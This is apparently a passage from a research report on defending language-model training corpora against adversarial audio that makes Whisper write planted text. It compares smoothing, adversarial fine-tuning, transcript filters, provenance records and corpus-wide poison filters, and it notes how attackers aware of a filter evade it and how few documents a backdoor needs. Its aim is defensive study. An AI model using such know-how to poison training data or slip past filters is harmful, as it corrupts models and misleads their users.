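Zeng and colleagues' method may no longer work. They assumed that attacks rarely transfer between models, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) weakens that assumption. Audio designed to fool Whisper small also caused errors in Whisper tiny and Whisper large, and in HuBERT and wav2vec2, which have a different design. The attack still transferred between Whisper models when the researchers added defences based on training or on processing the audio. People who transcribed the same audio got only 5.47% of the words wrong.

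Errors that spread between recognisers harm accuracy more than detection. If two recognisers fail in different ways, their transcripts still disagree, and the builder can discard the passage. The comparison fails only if both write the same false text. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* gives evidence that errors can spread between recognisers, but not that a sentence chosen by an attacker can.

A fine-tuned copy of Whisper is a poor check on Whisper's transcripts because untargeted attacks transfer so well between the two models. A recogniser trained on Whisper's transcripts may also be a weaker check than an unrelated one, though no study cited here measured how much weaker.

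### Making the recogniser harder to fool

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a recording before the recogniser transcribes it. The noise can drown out a carefully designed disturbance, while a recogniser that is robust to noise can still transcribe the speech. Whisper is unusually robust to noise, so Olivier and Raj tried the method on its base model. The table shows the WER on audiobook clips without an attack and under untargeted attacks of two strengths.

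| Added noise | No attack | Attack at 35 decibels | Attack at 40 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 90.3% | 80.4% |
| Less | 9.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| More | 18.9% | 37.6% | 27.8% |

The smaller amount of noise removed most of the errors the attack had caused, and adding more made every result worse. But even the smaller amount raised the error rate on ordinary speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, which would mean about 230 extra errors in a 3,750-word lecture. Few builders would accept that error rate in a million transcripts of unaltered audio to protect against an attack that nobody has reported. They could instead keep the transcript of the original audio and transcribe a noisy copy only for comparison, but Olivier and Raj did not test this.

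Olivier and Raj write that randomised smoothing is "not a silver bullet". Its mathematical guarantee covers only disturbances up to a certain total energy. They also used only a small model. They expected larger models to do better, which is plausible because larger models handle ordinary noise much better.

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the recogniser instead of the recording. Developers alter recordings, pair them with the correct transcripts, and train the recogniser on them together with ordinary speech. In the standard version, they design the alterations to fool the model they are training. Nafez and colleagues had the narrower aim of protecting a private copy of a public recogniser from an attacker who has only the public one. Their method, TransferBreaker, therefore trains the copy on alterations that fool the public model and on others that fool both models. It also trains the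 copy to represent an altered recording internally much as the public model represents the clean version.

Across four recognisers and three languages, TransferBreaker reduced the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, while standard adversarial fine-tuning reduced it only to 42.8%. TransferBreaker raised the WER on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. Randomised smoothing raised it much more, although the tests of TransferBreaker and randomised smoothing used different models, languages and attacks.

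Nafez and colleagues also tried cleaning the audio before transcription. One program removed noise, and another used a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to rebuild the recording without the disturbance. The table gives the results for Whisper medium on Portuguese.

| Defence | WER on clean speech | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| Noise removal | 14.2% | 62.5% |
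| Rebuilding with a diffusion model | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 16.1% | 42.9% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Neither cleaning program worked well, though cleaning has the advantage of needing no change to the recogniser. Noise removal left most of the damage in place, and the diffusion model more than doubled the errors on clean speech.

TransferBreaker's main drawback is its longer training time. One pass through about 30 hours of Polish speech took 5.2 hours for Whisper medium, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Transcription takes no longer than before. The training also works with very little data. For Finnish, about two and a half hours of recordings before augmentation were enough to reduce the WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0%.

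The protection depends partly on secrecy. Nafez and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and uses it to train a substitute for the private model. In the six combinations of model and language where they tried this, TransferBreaker's average WER rose from 24.0% to 43.1%. When they used the weights to attack the protected models directly, the average WER was between 54% and 61%. Builders of open corpora may want to publish their recogniser so that others can reproduce the transcripts, but this would give attackers the weights needed for a direct attack.

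All of these attacks were untargeted. Nafez and colleagues point out that a recogniser that always wrote the correct words could not write the attacker's, but they say their method does not guarantee this. At a WER of 27.8%, a transcript could easily contain a false sentence. Making a protected model write exact words is probably still harder than making it err, and a targeted test would show how much harder.

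Whisper as downloaded does not have this protection, so a builder would have to fine-tune it first. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each language and did not report results for English, the language of the Common Pile's transcripts.

### Filters for machine transcripts

The best-developed transcript filters come from people who train new speech recognisers on pseudo-labels. Distil-Whisper's developers, for example, selected the best of Whisper's transcripts with what they called "a simple word error rate heuristic" (quoted in Zolkepli). A word error rate requires a second transcript for comparison, which the developers had because their speech collections already came with text. They discarded passages where Whisper's transcript differed too much from that text.

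The same filter could catch a false sentence in a short passage if the existing transcript was accurate, but people who transcribe videos in bulk usually do so because they have no accurate transcript. Some uploaders provide captions that a builder could use for comparison. These help catch accidental errors and tampering by someone other than the uploader, but they are a poor check on an uploader who intends to deceive, since that person controls both the sound and the captions.

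NVIDIA's Granary, a collection for training recognisers in 25 languages, has a longer pipeline. Zolkepli quotes its stages as "segmentation, two-pass inference, hallucination filtering, and punctuation restoration". Two-pass inference means running a recogniser over the audio twice. The benefit of a second pass depends on whether it repeats the errors of the first. The probability that both passes contain the same false text is

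$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{first}) \times P(\text{second} \mid \text{first})$$

If two transcription passes each had an independent 1% chance of inventing a particular sentence, both would invent it in about one of every 10,000 recordings. Accidental inventions may be fairly close to independent, since Koenecke and colleagues found that they usually change from one run to the next.

Adversarial audio is different because the attacker designs it to make a particular model output particular words. If that model transcribes the altered recording twice, it will probably make the same error both times, so the second factor could be close to 1. Two matching passes would then give the builder false confidence. A second pass with an unrelated recogniser would be a better test. Cutting the recording at different points might also help if the disturbance's effect depends on where a window starts, but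 no study cited here measured this.

Granary's hallucination filter, voice activity detection and lists of stock phrases all remove text that recognisers tend to invent by accident. Aparin and colleagues used steering to reduce such text from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3 on their full set of non-speech sounds. None of these developers report testing their methods on adversarial audio. The methods are still worth using against accidental hallucinations, and removing some of these would also make planted text easier to find.

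Filters that check only the transcript would miss the fluent errors Whisper makes under attack, which Nafez and colleagues say carry "no surface signal that an error occurred".

### Selecting sources and keeping records

No one has measured how well a list of approved channels, like the Common Pile's, works against adversarial audio. A builder could limit the risk from approved channels by capping the number of transcripts from each one. With a cap of 100, no single channel could supply the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. But the cap would leave at most about 200,000 transcripts from the roughly 2,000 channels, less than a fifth of the 1.1 million that Kandpal and colleagues collected.

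Provenance records don't keep altered audio out, but they make it possible to trace a suspicious sentence and remove related text. Many collections already store a link to each video. A fuller record would also include:

- the channel and the date of collection
- a digital fingerprint of the exact audio file
- the recogniser, its version and its settings
- the start and end time of each passage

With such a record, someone who found a false sentence could find the ten seconds of video it came from. If the sound did not match the text, the builder could transcribe the file again with the same recogniser, check whether the error came back, and look for similar errors in everything else from that channel. The builder could then remove all of it from the next release, including any automatic translations.

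A link alone is not enough for this. The uploader may delete the video, and the platform may convert it to another format, which could weaken the disturbance and make the error impossible to reproduce. Keeping the audio would solve the problem. At 64 kilobits per second, 470,000 hours would take up about 13.5 terabytes. That is more than 700 times the size of the Common Pile's filtered transcripts, but an organisation that trains language models could easily afford to store it.

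Removing the passage from the corpus does not change models that have already trained on it, or copies of the corpus that other people have downloaded. In those cases, the record only helps to establish which models were trained on the passage and which datasets contain it.

### Filters that look for patterns across a corpus

To change a large model, an attacker needs many examples that teach it the same thing. A filter can therefore look for suspicious patterns across documents, even when each document seems normal by itself.

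Ordinary deduplication can miss a false sentence repeated in otherwise different lectures, because it removes only documents that are nearly identical throughout. Searching for repeated sentences would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag sponsors' messages, greetings and quotations, and an attacker could evade it by rewording the claim each time. Rewriting the corpus with a language model is no substitute for detection, because it tends to keep fluent false claims.

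Multimodal poison filters also check whether the two halves of each example belong together. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for collections of images and text. For each image, the filter finds similar images and checks whether their texts are also similar, then does the same starting from the text. It also looks for phrases that recur across otherwise different examples, and tests whether removing a phrase makes the text fit the image's neighbours better. It ranks the examples on each measure and removes those that stand out in several rankings. It sets the amount to remove without being given the amount of poison in the data.

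In tests with 19 attacks, the software removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Thirteen of the attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time. With one attack, however, the software removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the success rate after training still went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

The weaknesses that Li and colleagues report would matter a great deal for transcripts:

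- In a test that varied the amount of one kind of poison, TraceGuard missed it at all four rates below 5%. In the Common Pile, 250 altered transcripts would be 0.025% of the transcripts.
- It removed 5–10% of clean collections from a single source, and 20% of a clean collection from mixed sources. A builder could mistake this for evidence of an attack.
- When the attacker knew about the filter, the share of poison it removed fell in one case to 12.67%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. With a different attack, the share fell to 1%, but the changes that hid the poison also made that attack much weaker.

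Li and colleagues did not test audio. A version for speech could check whether recordings that sound alike have similar transcripts, but lectures by the same speaker on different subjects sound alike and have very different transcripts. The check would have to focus on the spoken words, which a second recogniser already provides.

The lack of an audio version is unsurprising, because most work on attacks against multimodal models concerns images. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, analysed 65 studies in detail, of which 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio. Their survey excludes models that only recognise speech, and therefore most of the research on Whisper.

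Any filter that compares audio with its transcript needs the audio. A dataset builder who has kept only the transcripts can only use text filters or re-download the recordings that the provenance records make it possible to retrieve.
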